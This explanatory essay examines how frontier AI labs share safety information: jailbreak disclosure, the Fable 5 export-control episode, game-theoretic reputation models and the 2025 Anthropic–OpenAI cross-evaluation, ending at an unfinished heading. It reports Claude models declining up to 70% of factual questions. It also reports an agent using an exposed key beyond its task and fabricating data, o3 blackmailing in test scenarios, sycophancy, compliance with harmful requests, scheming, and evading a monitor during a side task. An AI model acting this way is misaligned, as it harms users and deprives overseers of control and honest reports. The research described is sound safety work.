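# Reputation and safety information sharing among AI developers under mandatory audits

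## What is shared, what is reported and what is audited

AI developers share safety information when they tell competitors how their models fail and how people misuse them. This mainly concerns frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The sharing is voluntary because, for the most part, no law requires it. Governments have started to require formal reports of serious incidents, and researchers have proposed that outside auditors check the labs' safety claims.

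A lab's own testers may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets it past its safeguards against, say, helping with a cyberattack. The lab can usually patch its own model, but the technique may well work on competitors' models too. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FLARE-AI* that some flaws affect many developers' systems at once, and that whoever finds one has to notify each developer separately. So the lab must decide whom to tell. If it tells no one, other companies' users remain exposed. If it tells a rival, it admits a weakness to that rival. Publishing the jailbreak warns everyone, including attackers, and telling the government may have consequences the lab can't control.

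A similar case occurred in June 2026, but another company found the problem. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic that also builds AI models, soon found prompts that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about another matter, and then with the Treasury Secretary. The next day, the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, from everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

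Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that when it ran the same tasks on other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the research (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Labs now have to consider this precedent when deciding whether to share a finding with officials, or with a company that talks to officials.

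### Kinds of safety information

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit, runs an exchange where its member labs share safety and security information. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the exchange covers only vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Other developers could also use test results, safety methods, and news of incidents and near misses. Depending on the kind of information, a developer that shares it may lose a competitive advantage, create evidence for a lawsuit or a regulator, embarrass itself, or help attackers.

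A vulnerability is a weakness that someone can exploit, such as susceptibility to a jailbreak or to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in a model's training data. Every developer whose model has the same weakness benefits from learning about it, but sharing the information risks exposing it to attackers. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that accounts for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score for this factor, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. A technique disclosed to a few rival developers falls somewhere between, depending on how well each of them keeps it confidential.

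Embarrassment and legal risk can also discourage labs from disclosing vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, observe that labs like to advertise models that withstand outside attack, which makes a successful jailbreak awkward to acknowledge. They also cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. It is hard to tell how far this fear explains the labs' behavior. When Barton-Cooper reported a serious jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company, now SpaceXAI, in October 2025, he got only an automated reply, but an overstretched safety team would explain that equally well.

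The word "universal" causes confusion because researchers use it in two senses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call a jailbreak "universal" if it works across many kinds of harmful request, while Longpre and colleagues use the word for a flaw that affects many systems. News of a flaw is immediately useful to a rival company only if the flaw also affects that company's models.

Threat information covers who is attacking, how they try to get in, and what traces they leave. *AI Integrity* (2026), a set of policy recommendations on protecting models from tampering, says that sharing it lets each company see attack patterns others have already met. Sharing causes a lab little embarrassment, since it can describe an attack without admitting that it worked. Labs sometimes also have a commercial interest in sharing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have pooled information on attempts, especially from China,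 to copy their models by harvesting outputs, according to the Hindustan Times (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). However, a lab that shares threat information risks revealing how it detects intruders.

A lab gives away more when it shares information about dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks. Competitors a few months behind learn what to test for, and governments gain time to prepare. But competitors also learn how far the lab has got, and the disclosure may draw government scrutiny. The labs' promises to share are correspondingly weak. Google says that it "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. The information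 "may" include test results and plans for reducing the risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked the passage down for the words "aims" and "may".

A lab can learn from a rival's test results which evaluations are worth running and how its own model compares. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating an agreement to test each other's commercial models, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*. A bad result embarrasses the lab whose model produced it, and some results are sensitive for other reasons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that testing whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons involves security information that could leak to a partner. They were writing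 about rival states, and judged evaluations a harder area for cooperation than common protocols. The problem is presumably milder for labs under one government.

Safety methods seem to be the easiest thing for labs to share. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) classes solutions to safety problems as low in exposure and low in competitive advantage, but notes that results, datasets and code can be hard to separate from product plans. Bucknall and colleagues add that some safety techniques also improve a model's performance, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A lab that shares such a technique helps its rivals improve their products as well as make them safer.

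Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a breach of policy. Other labs with similar products can check their own for the same failure. Incidents carry the most legal risk for the lab that had them, because someone may have a claim against it.

A near miss caused no serious harm but could have. OpenAI has disclosed events that arguably qualify. In one, Mint reports, an AI agent used an exposed access key to try to retrieve data during training and, when that failed, made up the data. Labs can learn much the same lessons from near misses as from incidents, with less liability, so near misses ought to be well suited to sharing. But a lab can usually keep one quiet without anybody outside noticing, so it risks little by not reporting it.

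### Sharing, reporting and audit

People often use "information sharing" and "incident reporting" interchangeably, and the Forum argues that this confusion leads to badly designed rules. It defines information sharing as an ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, which participants offer before anything has gone wrong. Each participant both gives and receives information, and the exchange depends on trust. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. It runs one way, from the company to the authority, and a law, regulation or order normally requires it.

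*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Unlike ordinary outside testing, an audit involves deep access to non-public information, which in the paper's proposal includes training processes, governance records and interviews with staff.

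| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuous | After a qualifying event, within a set period | Periodic, with reviews after major changes and some continuous monitoring |
| Direction | Between all participants | From developer to authority | Auditor collects evidence from the developer, then issues findings |
| Recipient | Mainly other developers; also governments and researchers | Regulator or other designated body | Board and executives, sometimes a regulator; a summary for the public |
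| Obligation | Voluntary | Usually law or an order | Contract, or law under a mandatory audit regime |

The audit column mostly describes what Brundage and colleagues want, rather than current practice. Labs now grant auditors access mainly through individual contracts, and outsiders rarely see the terms.

Sharing, reporting and auditing also differ in who or what determines the content. In voluntary sharing, the developer chooses it. In reporting, the legal definition of an incident determines it, and everything below the threshold is left out. An auditor with proper access can ask for failed tests or near misses that the developer would not have volunteered and was not required to report.

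The reporting threshold is contentious. The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses and other early signals better than formal reports do, and that overly broad definitions would obscure the serious cases. This argument has some merit, but the Forum's members are the companies that a broad reporting duty would bind. The Forum itself takes no part in compulsory reporting, as its slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST (2026), the US standards institute, show.

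Some arrangements fit more than one category. After the Fable 5 affair, Anthropic committed to notifying the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. This resembles incident reporting because a specific event triggers the notice and it goes to an authority, but the commitment is voluntary.

### How one lab learns of another's problem

News of a problem can reach a competitor through private exchange, public disclosure, an outside tester that works for both companies, or a regulator.

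Private exchange may be a phone call between security teams or a standing arrangement such as the FMF's. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of it happens. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. They found little evidence that developers pass the reports they receive to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The FMF's *Progress Update* says that its members have exchanged jailbreak collections and improved safety protocols. Both accounts can be true, because Longpre and colleagues traced flaws submitted by outside researchers, while the FMF's channel is confidential by design. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much the labs use the channel.

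Public disclosure reaches every developer at once, including those outside the Forum. It also reaches attackers, so the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* puts its publications through expert review before release. Sometimes one lab discloses another's problem. On the day of the export controls, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same level of capability as that described in the report behind the order.

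Outside testers often work with several companies. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, tests models for many frontier developers before release, and Brundage and colleagues expect auditors with several clients to spot common patterns and spread good practice. Confidentiality terms can hinder this sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI both run bounty programs that pay outsiders for jailbreaks in areas such as biological weapons, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that the non-disclosure terms do not clearly allow a participant to warn a second company whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer program for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 does allow it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like an independent clearinghouse to receive and grade each report and notify all affected labs at the same time. Computer security has had such a body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. Longpre and colleagues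 have built a reporting tool that can send one submission to many developers and coordinators, but it depends on labs choosing to take part.

A regulator that collects reports from every developer could warn them all about what it learns, but whether it does depends on its rules and staff. *AI Integrity* recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a center to share threat intelligence among frontier developers, data center operators and security agencies. The US government's AI Action Plan also proposes a center, but for the critical infrastructure sectors that use AI rather than the companies that develop it.

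*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They ranked trusted systems for sharing information about threats, incidents and lessons second in importance among the security measures they considered, but sixth for cost-effectiveness.

A lab that shares safety information privately gets nothing enforceable in return. It may earn a reputation for fair dealing through its conduct, and other labs may treat it accordingly. The labs also have a collective reputation to protect, since one company's failure can damage the standing of all. Are these motives strong enough to keep fierce competitors sharing information? When reports and outside audits become mandatory, do labs tell one another more, or do they disclose only what the rules require? What happened in nuclear power, aviation, hospitals, chemicals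 and computer security, where people have had much longer to try different combinations of private sharing and mandatory oversight?

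## How reputation can sustain sharing between rivals

Suppose two labs each learn something every few months that would help the other, such as a jailbreak that works on both their models. A lab that shares loses c, which covers staff time, embarrassment and the missed chance to have the safer product. Its rival gains b, since it can fix the flaw before attackers find it. As long as b exceeds c, both labs do better if both share than if neither does.

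In any single round, though, the labs face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by withholding information. If its rival shares, a lab gets b − c by sharing and b by withholding. If its rival withholds, the lab loses c by sharing and nothing by withholding. Withholding is better by c in both cases, so two self-interested labs end up with zero when each could have had b − c if both had shared.

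Because labs deal with each other repeatedly, each can share safety information until it catches the other withholding, and then stop sharing with it permanently. A good reputation is therefore worth all the future information a lab would lose if caught withholding.

### The threshold for sharing

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a lab gives the next round compared with this one. This weight reflects the lab's impatience and the chance that there will be a next round. Let q be the chance that the rival notices when the lab withholds safety information.

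If both labs always share, each gets b − c now, δ(b − c) from the next round, δ²(b − c) from the one after, and so on, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − δ). A lab that withholds once saves c today. With probability q it loses everything from the next round onward, which is worth δ(b − c)/(1 − δ) today. Sharing is therefore the better choice if

c ≤ qδ(b − c)/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

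δ ≥ c / (c + q(b − c)).

A lab that plans to withhold in every round faces the same condition. The table shows the lowest δ at which sharing can last when b is 5. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real lab.

| Cost to the sharer | Rival always notices | Rival notices half the time | Rival notices one time in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| c = 2 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
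| c = 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

When c is 2, a lab that is always caught withholding information will share even if it cares less than half as much about the next round as about this one. If it is caught only one time in four, it has to care almost three quarters as much to share. If c is larger than b, no δ is high enough to make it share.

Meeting the threshold makes sharing possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each lab expects the other to withhold, withholding is the best reply at any δ. The threshold also assumes the harshest penalty, a permanent end to sharing. Labs that resume sharing after a while need a higher δ, because each loses less by withholding.

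### Why AI is a hard case

A lab may believe that the race will end with one winner, after which nobody will need its rivals' goodwill. Suppose it sees a one in three chance of this happening before the next round, and would otherwise weight that round at 0.95. Its δ is then about 0.63. With c at 2, that is enough if the rival notices at least half the time, but not if it notices one time in four. A known end date would be worse for sharing. No lab has a reason to share in the last round, so the threat of a break has no force in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

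Turnover among the leading labs has mixed effects. A lab that expects to fall behind the leaders, or expects its partner to, anticipates fewer future exchanges and so has less reason to protect its reputation. But a lab that leads now and may trail next year has good reason to maintain relations with rivals who may then know more than it does. A lab with a large and secure lead has the least reason to share, since a laggard can tell it little. *The IAEA Solution* models competition between great powers in which the leader receives a concession instead of information. The leader shares technical discoveries, and in return the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards of supremacy are high, this pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two powers is neither too large nor too small.

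Detecting withholding may be the bigger problem, because a lab that says nothing may have nothing to tell. Its rival might notice that the lab's model already resists a jailbreak the lab never mentioned, but good general safeguards would also explain that. An outside audit could raise q by establishing what a lab knew and when.

A lab can also be suspected of withholding when it has shared everything. Suppose that the exchange breaks down in one round out of four when a lab withholds, but also in one out of twenty when both labs share everything, because one mistakes the other's silence for withholding. With b at 5 and c at 2, the threshold rises from 0.73 to 0.80, because the mistakes make the relationship less valuable and sharing less effective at preserving it.

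Slow detection has a similar effect. If the rival always finds out, but only after three rounds, the lab that withholds collects b in each of those rounds and nothing afterward. Sharing then lasts only if δ³ is at least c/b, which raises the threshold for δ to 0.74.

### Reputation among third parties

In the case considered so far, a lab that withholds information risks losing only the cooperation of the rival it deceived. Usually, others also hear about bad conduct and act on it. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled this with medieval merchants who might never meet the same partner twice. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, and the partner loses β. Under their rule, the next merchant to meet a cheat cheats him as punishment, even if the two are strangers. If everyone knows how everyone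 else has behaved, nobody gains by breaking the rule as long as the discount factor δ is at least the larger of β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β).

In the example of the two labs, b = 5 and c = 2. Rescaling these payoffs so that mutual sharing is worth 1 gives an α of 5/3 and a β of 2/3, and both expressions in the formula equal 0.40. That is the same threshold as for two labs that deal only with each other and notice everything. So a lab needn't deal often with any one rival, as long as it deals often with the group and the others learn how it has behaved.

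The arrangement collapses when news of cheating doesn't spread. Milgrom and colleagues show that if no two traders ever meet again and none knows a partner's past, all of them cheat at every opportunity. Their solution is a judge who keeps records but cannot enforce anything. Before a deal, a trader pays the judge to find out whether the partner has unpaid judgments. Only a trader who made this inquiry can complain if he is cheated, and complaining costs him more. The judge may award damages, and the cheat may refuse to pay, but the refusal goes on record and ends his honest trade. Traders thus have a selfish reason to check records, and their checking helps everyone else. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade and the inquiry costs a third of the profit, yet the system holds with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9.

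The paper draws on the Champagne fairs, a hub of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, but the historians Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts there. This does not undermine the model's logic, but it makes the fairs poor evidence that merchants could manage without public authority.

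Avner Greif, an economic historian, described a simpler arrangement among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the medieval Mediterranean. They hired one another as agents in distant ports, and a trader who cheated one of them could expect the others to refuse to hire him. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite Greif's case in *Sustaining Cooperation* and observe that exclusion is a powerful threat in small groups whose members can see accurately what each has done. Larger groups with poorer information may have to rely on contagion, in which one act of cheating sets off others. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) gave an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only his own experience. Cheating spreads distrust from partner to partner, and the fear of setting this off keeps people honest. According to Milgrom and colleagues, Kandori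 considered the system "brittle" because even a minor disturbance can end honest trade.

Frontier labs meet some of these conditions. They are few in number, deal with one another repeatedly, and can shut a company out of a private exchange. This makes them more like the Maghribi traders than the crowd at a fair. The Frontier Model Forum could keep the kind of record the judge keeps, though outsiders can't tell whether it tracks which members contribute and which only listen.

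The judge also depends on complaints. A merchant who receives bad cloth knows that someone cheated him, but a lab may never learn that a rival withheld information from it.

Punishing a rival is also awkward for labs. In the merchants' game, cheating a cheat is profitable, but a lab that stops warning a rival about jailbreaks leaves the rival's users exposed and may look reckless if someone gets hurt. The threat of exclusion won't deter a lab that expects the warnings to continue whatever it does. Its rivals could withhold something less urgent, such as early access to new tests, but a milder penalty requires a higher δ to sustain sharing.

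### The reputation that labs have in common

Customers and legislators often can't tell which labs are careful, so they judge each one partly by the conduct of all. Tirole explains in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1993; final version 1996) that a group's reputation matters when outsiders see only part of each member's conduct and infer the rest from what they know about the group. If they saw all of it, they wouldn't need the group's reputation, and if they saw none of it, no member would have a reason to behave well.

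This gives labs a stake in one another's safety. Suppose a warning to a rival prevents a failure that would have done the sharer 1 unit of damage through lost public trust. The sharer's net loss from sharing then falls from 2 to 1. If the rival notices withholding one time in four, the threshold drops from 0.73 to 0.50. If the damage to the sharer were 2 or more, a lab would warn its rivals even without the threat of exclusion. Nuclear operators are the standard example of this sort of common stake.

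However, a shared reputation also gives labs a reason to hide bad news together. They can protect the group's standing by warning each other privately, but publicizing even a competitor's failure may damage it. Labs could therefore share information freely with each other while telling outsiders very little. Competition can also outweigh their shared interest. If customers can tell the labs apart, a rival's public failure may bring a lab new business, which gives it less reason to help prevent such failures.

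Tirole's model also suggests that a lost collective reputation is hard to recover. In the model, some agents never cheat, some always do, and opportunists weigh the gain from cheating against the harm to their record. Employers see that record imperfectly and offer the better jobs only to agents they trust. Tirole then raises the gain from cheating for a single period. The opportunists who cheat spoil their records and have less to lose from cheating again. Newcomers arrive with clean records, but employers can't reliably distinguish them from the rest. Honesty therefore earns newcomers little, so they cheat too, and the corruption continues after the people who started it have left.

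A single period of strict enforcement has no comparable lasting effect in the other direction. Tirole presents this asymmetry as an example, not a general result. If it carried over to AI, a new lab would gain little from careful practices once the public had stopped trusting the industry.

### When sharing replaces a lab's own work

Economists who study computer security have found a reason for firms to withhold information even when sharing it costs nothing. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each spend money to prevent breaches. When one firm shares information, part of its spending also protects the other.

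Suppose each firm would spend 100 on its own, each shares half of what it learns, and a partner's information is as good as the firm's own. Each firm then cuts its spending to about 67 and is as well protected as before, because it gains the other 33 or so from its partner. If one firm stops sharing, its partner has to spend 100 again. Half of that still benefits the firm that stopped, which now needs to spend only 50. The partner has the same incentive to stop, so in the end neither shares anything. Gordon and colleagues find that this is the only equilibrium when firms choose for themselves how much to share and nothing else rewards them for sharing.

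Enforced sharing always lowers each firm's total expected cost in this model, but it doesn't always make the firms more secure. In one numerical example, a firm that receives its partner's information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The saving is worth more to the firm than the added risk. Much of the harm from a breach at an AI lab could fall on the public, so a lab might make that trade when society would not want it to.

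As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues propose that the sharing organisation charge each member for the losses other members actually suffer, and pay that member a fixed subsidy in return. Each firm would then bear the full cost of withholding information. But the organisation would have to verify every loss, and labs that hesitate even to admit to a jailbreak are unlikely to share the financial records needed to do so.

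Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by including customers in their model. Two firms choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then compete on price. Sharing carries a "leakage cost", since news of a firm's breaches may get out and drive customers away. Sharing also makes customers more confident in the rival's product. The rival can then charge more, which relieves the pressure on the first firm to cut its price. Under these conditions, when one firm shares or invests more, the other responds by doing more of both. Firms also share more when their products are close substitutes, because they have more to gain from weaker price competition.

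Neither firm would share anything if sharing made customers less confident in the firm that receives the information. The result also requires that heavy investment by one firm not take too many customers from the other. For it to apply to AI developers, business customers would have to know that labs exchange safety information, and value it. The mechanism works through prices, so it is weaker if labs mainly compete to release the most capable model first.

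Which model fits better probably depends on the kind of information shared. A list of working jailbreaks can save a rival weeks of testing, so sharing it encourages the free riding that Gordon and colleagues describe. A report of a new kind of attack may show a lab that it has underinvested. Gordon and colleagues rule out this second effect by assuming that a partner's information never raises the value of a firm's own spending.

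### Knowing how far ahead a rival is

Information about a rival's progress can have very different effects from information about a flaw. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Teams also have a level of enmity, ranging from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

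For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. When capability can go up to 4, so that talent matters more than cutting corners, the last two figures fall to 8% and 23%. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are known, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close behind, which happens more often than both teams being weak.

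When enmity is low, public information can instead be less risky than private information. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the risk is 67% with public information and 78% with private information. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need for any agreement to slow down.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, questioned the assumption that the highest score always wins. They added luck to a version with two rival states and found that openness leads the states to compete less if it reveals a wide gap between them, but to give up safety to win if it reveals a narrow one. In their main illustration, public information is more dangerous than secrecy only if small leads are very likely to decide the race. The two are equally dangerous when a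 state whose lead is half of what it could gain by abandoning safety altogether would win about 95% of the time. If luck matters more than that, openness is safer.

In both models the competitors choose once, so they can't respond to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can agree to keep pace with safety research, each threatening to race forever if the other breaks the agreement. But each firm sees the other's AI models only when they are deployed, some time after they are developed.

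When the risk is low, the firms race however short the delay, and when it is high enough, restraint can last however long the delay. In between, restraint can last only if the delay is short, because a firm that speeds up in secret keeps its lead after its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator placed in each company.

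Labs repeatedly release new AI systems and react to each other's releases, so the model in which rivals keep responding to each other seems closer to their present situation. Armstrong and colleagues' warning would apply more strongly if labs came to believe that the next system would decide the race.

Their warning is not a reason to keep safety methods secret. Suppose labs share a technique that halves the speed they lose for any given level of safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, this has the same effect as doubling the range of capability. In the example with a maximum capability of 2 and full public information, it would cut the risk of disaster from 42% to 23%.

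Sharing capability information also hurts a lab more, because rivals can use it to catch up. If this raises c from 2 to 4 while b stays at 5, the threshold doubles to 0.80, even when the rival notices everything. Labs that want to cooperate on dangerous-capability testing could therefore start by sharing their tests and the safeguards that worked, while withholding the scores of unreleased models.

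## What AI developers have shared with one another

By March 2025, every member of the Frontier Model Forum had signed an agreement to share safety information with the others. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. According to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working out with members' experts and lawyers what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. Members share only information that helps manage serious risks to public safety and national security, such as chemical and biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, so a lab that found its chatbot encouraging users' delusions would probably have to warn its rivals some other way.

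Before the 2025 agreement, the Forum briefed other members when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. It also helped alert the right researchers at each company. This required little of the two labs, since they were publishing the material anyway. The 2025 agreement also covers unpublished information, which only members receive.

The Forum did not announce how recipients may use the information. A lab could use a rival's list of jailbreaks to strengthen its own safeguards, but it could also tell business customers that the rival's model is easier to break. The members presumably agreed on some limits, because few companies would contribute without them.

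In its 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum lists security vulnerabilities, jailbreak collections and safety protocols as examples of shared information. None of these is a dangerous capability, although the agreement covers those too. The update is short and may leave such cases out, but the pattern is what one would expect if labs share most readily when sharing harms their interests least. The Forum has also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or cybersecurity that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose.

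Outsiders cannot check much of this. The Forum gives no figures for how much members share or how often they decline to, and it mentions no penalty for withholding. If reputation keeps the exchange going, members that contribute more should receive more, and members that only listen should eventually lose access. Outsiders cannot distinguish this pattern from one in which two companies contribute everything and the rest only listen.

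### Copying, where safety and profit coincide

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported in a story carried by the Hindustan Times that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation". In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, which is much cheaper than starting from scratch. Labs routinely do this with their own models. Distillation is adversarial when someone collects a competitor's answers without permission. OpenAI confirmed its participation, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

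Each lab sees only the requests sent to its own models, so sharing information can expose a copier who spreads requests across several companies. The labs also cite safety as a reason to share. Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying its models, says copies often lack the safeguards that keep the originals from helping with dangerous tasks.

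But the labs would have had reason to cooperate even if the copies were safe. US officials estimate that unauthorized distillation costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. A cheap copy of one lab's model can take customers from all of them, so a lab can benefit from warning its rivals even if they never return the favor, and reputation isn't needed to explain this kind of sharing.

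Even so, the labs limited what they shared. People familiar with the effort said the labs were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to exchange. If legal doubt can limit profitable sharing, it probably limits less profitable sharing more.

### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a much fuller record of an exchange between them. In June and early July 2025, each ran its internal safety tests on models that the other already sold. Each relaxed some of its own models' usual filters so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. Both companies published their findings on August 27.

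*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. The testers mainly used an automated agent that played users in thousands of simulated conversations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event, when their background instructions encouraged it, and a direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Every model from either company except o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or going along with what they believe.

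In a separate set of invented scenarios that gave models an opportunity for blackmail, o3 blackmailed in 9% of samples and the smaller o4-mini in 1%. The team had to alter the scenarios for these two models, so the figures can't be compared with those for the others. Bowman and colleagues regard such results as proof that the behavior can occur, not as a measure of how often it would.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both did very well at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and both, like o3, got a perfect score on a test of keeping a password secret. On factual questions without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. As a result, they made few errors but were less useful. In one of these tests, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses, but also more false ones.

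OpenAI also tested the models in 13 scenarios that tempted them to deceive, running each 100 times. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a situation where using the tool would produce a much better result. Sonnet 4 and o3 schemed least overall, and OpenAI found almost no difference between the two companies' models.

Both labs pointed out where their own tests were unfair to the other. OpenAI checked many of the apparent failures on one jailbreak test by hand and concluded that errors by its automatic grader explained most of the gap between the Claude models and its own best ones. Bowman and colleagues warned that they had connected OpenAI's models to tools through a text-only system built for Claude, which almost certainly caused many of those models' mistakes. They also reported that Claude models were better than OpenAI's at carrying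 out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, though they attributed most of that difference to the same kind of technical problem.

This is some of the best evidence that reputation affects how labs treat each other. The two companies exchanged results before publishing them side by side, so either could have answered an unfair report with one of its own. Outside researchers could also have repeated many of the tests, since the models were publicly available. A lab caught exaggerating would have lost credibility with the people it most needs to convince about its own safety work.

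The stakes were low, however, because all the models had been on the market for some time. Neither lab learned of a danger before the public was exposed to it. By the time the reports appeared, OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Opus 4.1, and both could say that the newer model had improved on some of the faults. Bowman and colleagues also expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organizing and each team has to work with models it doesn't know well. Publishing the tests, by contrast, lets every developer use them.

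The exchange also continued despite a commercial dispute. On August 1, after the testing but before publication, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude through the API, the interface that developers use to build on a model. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that OpenAI's engineers had been using Anthropic's coding tool while testing GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing ones. According to Slashdot's account of WIRED's reporting, *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, OpenAI replied that comparing models was standard practice and called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

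Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Such evaluations may be hard to separate from competitive research. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* notes that OpenAI had reportedly compared the two companies' models on coding and writing, and also on prompts about self-harm and child sexual abuse material. Knowing how a rival's model handles such prompts helps a lab make its own product both safer and more competitive.

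The API dispute suggests that a lab could penalize a rival without putting the rival's users at risk, by withdrawing something of commercial value while keeping the safety channel open. However, Anthropic used this penalty for what it saw as a commercial offense, and no lab is publicly known to have used it against a rival for withholding safety information.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, called for more cross-testing when the 2025 results came out, but the next known attempt came a year later. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026). Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to retain data from the tests. A contract makes cooperation less dependent on goodwill, particularly over data that could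 help a competitor. But like the first exercise, the deal would leave out unreleased models.

### Criticizing a rival in public

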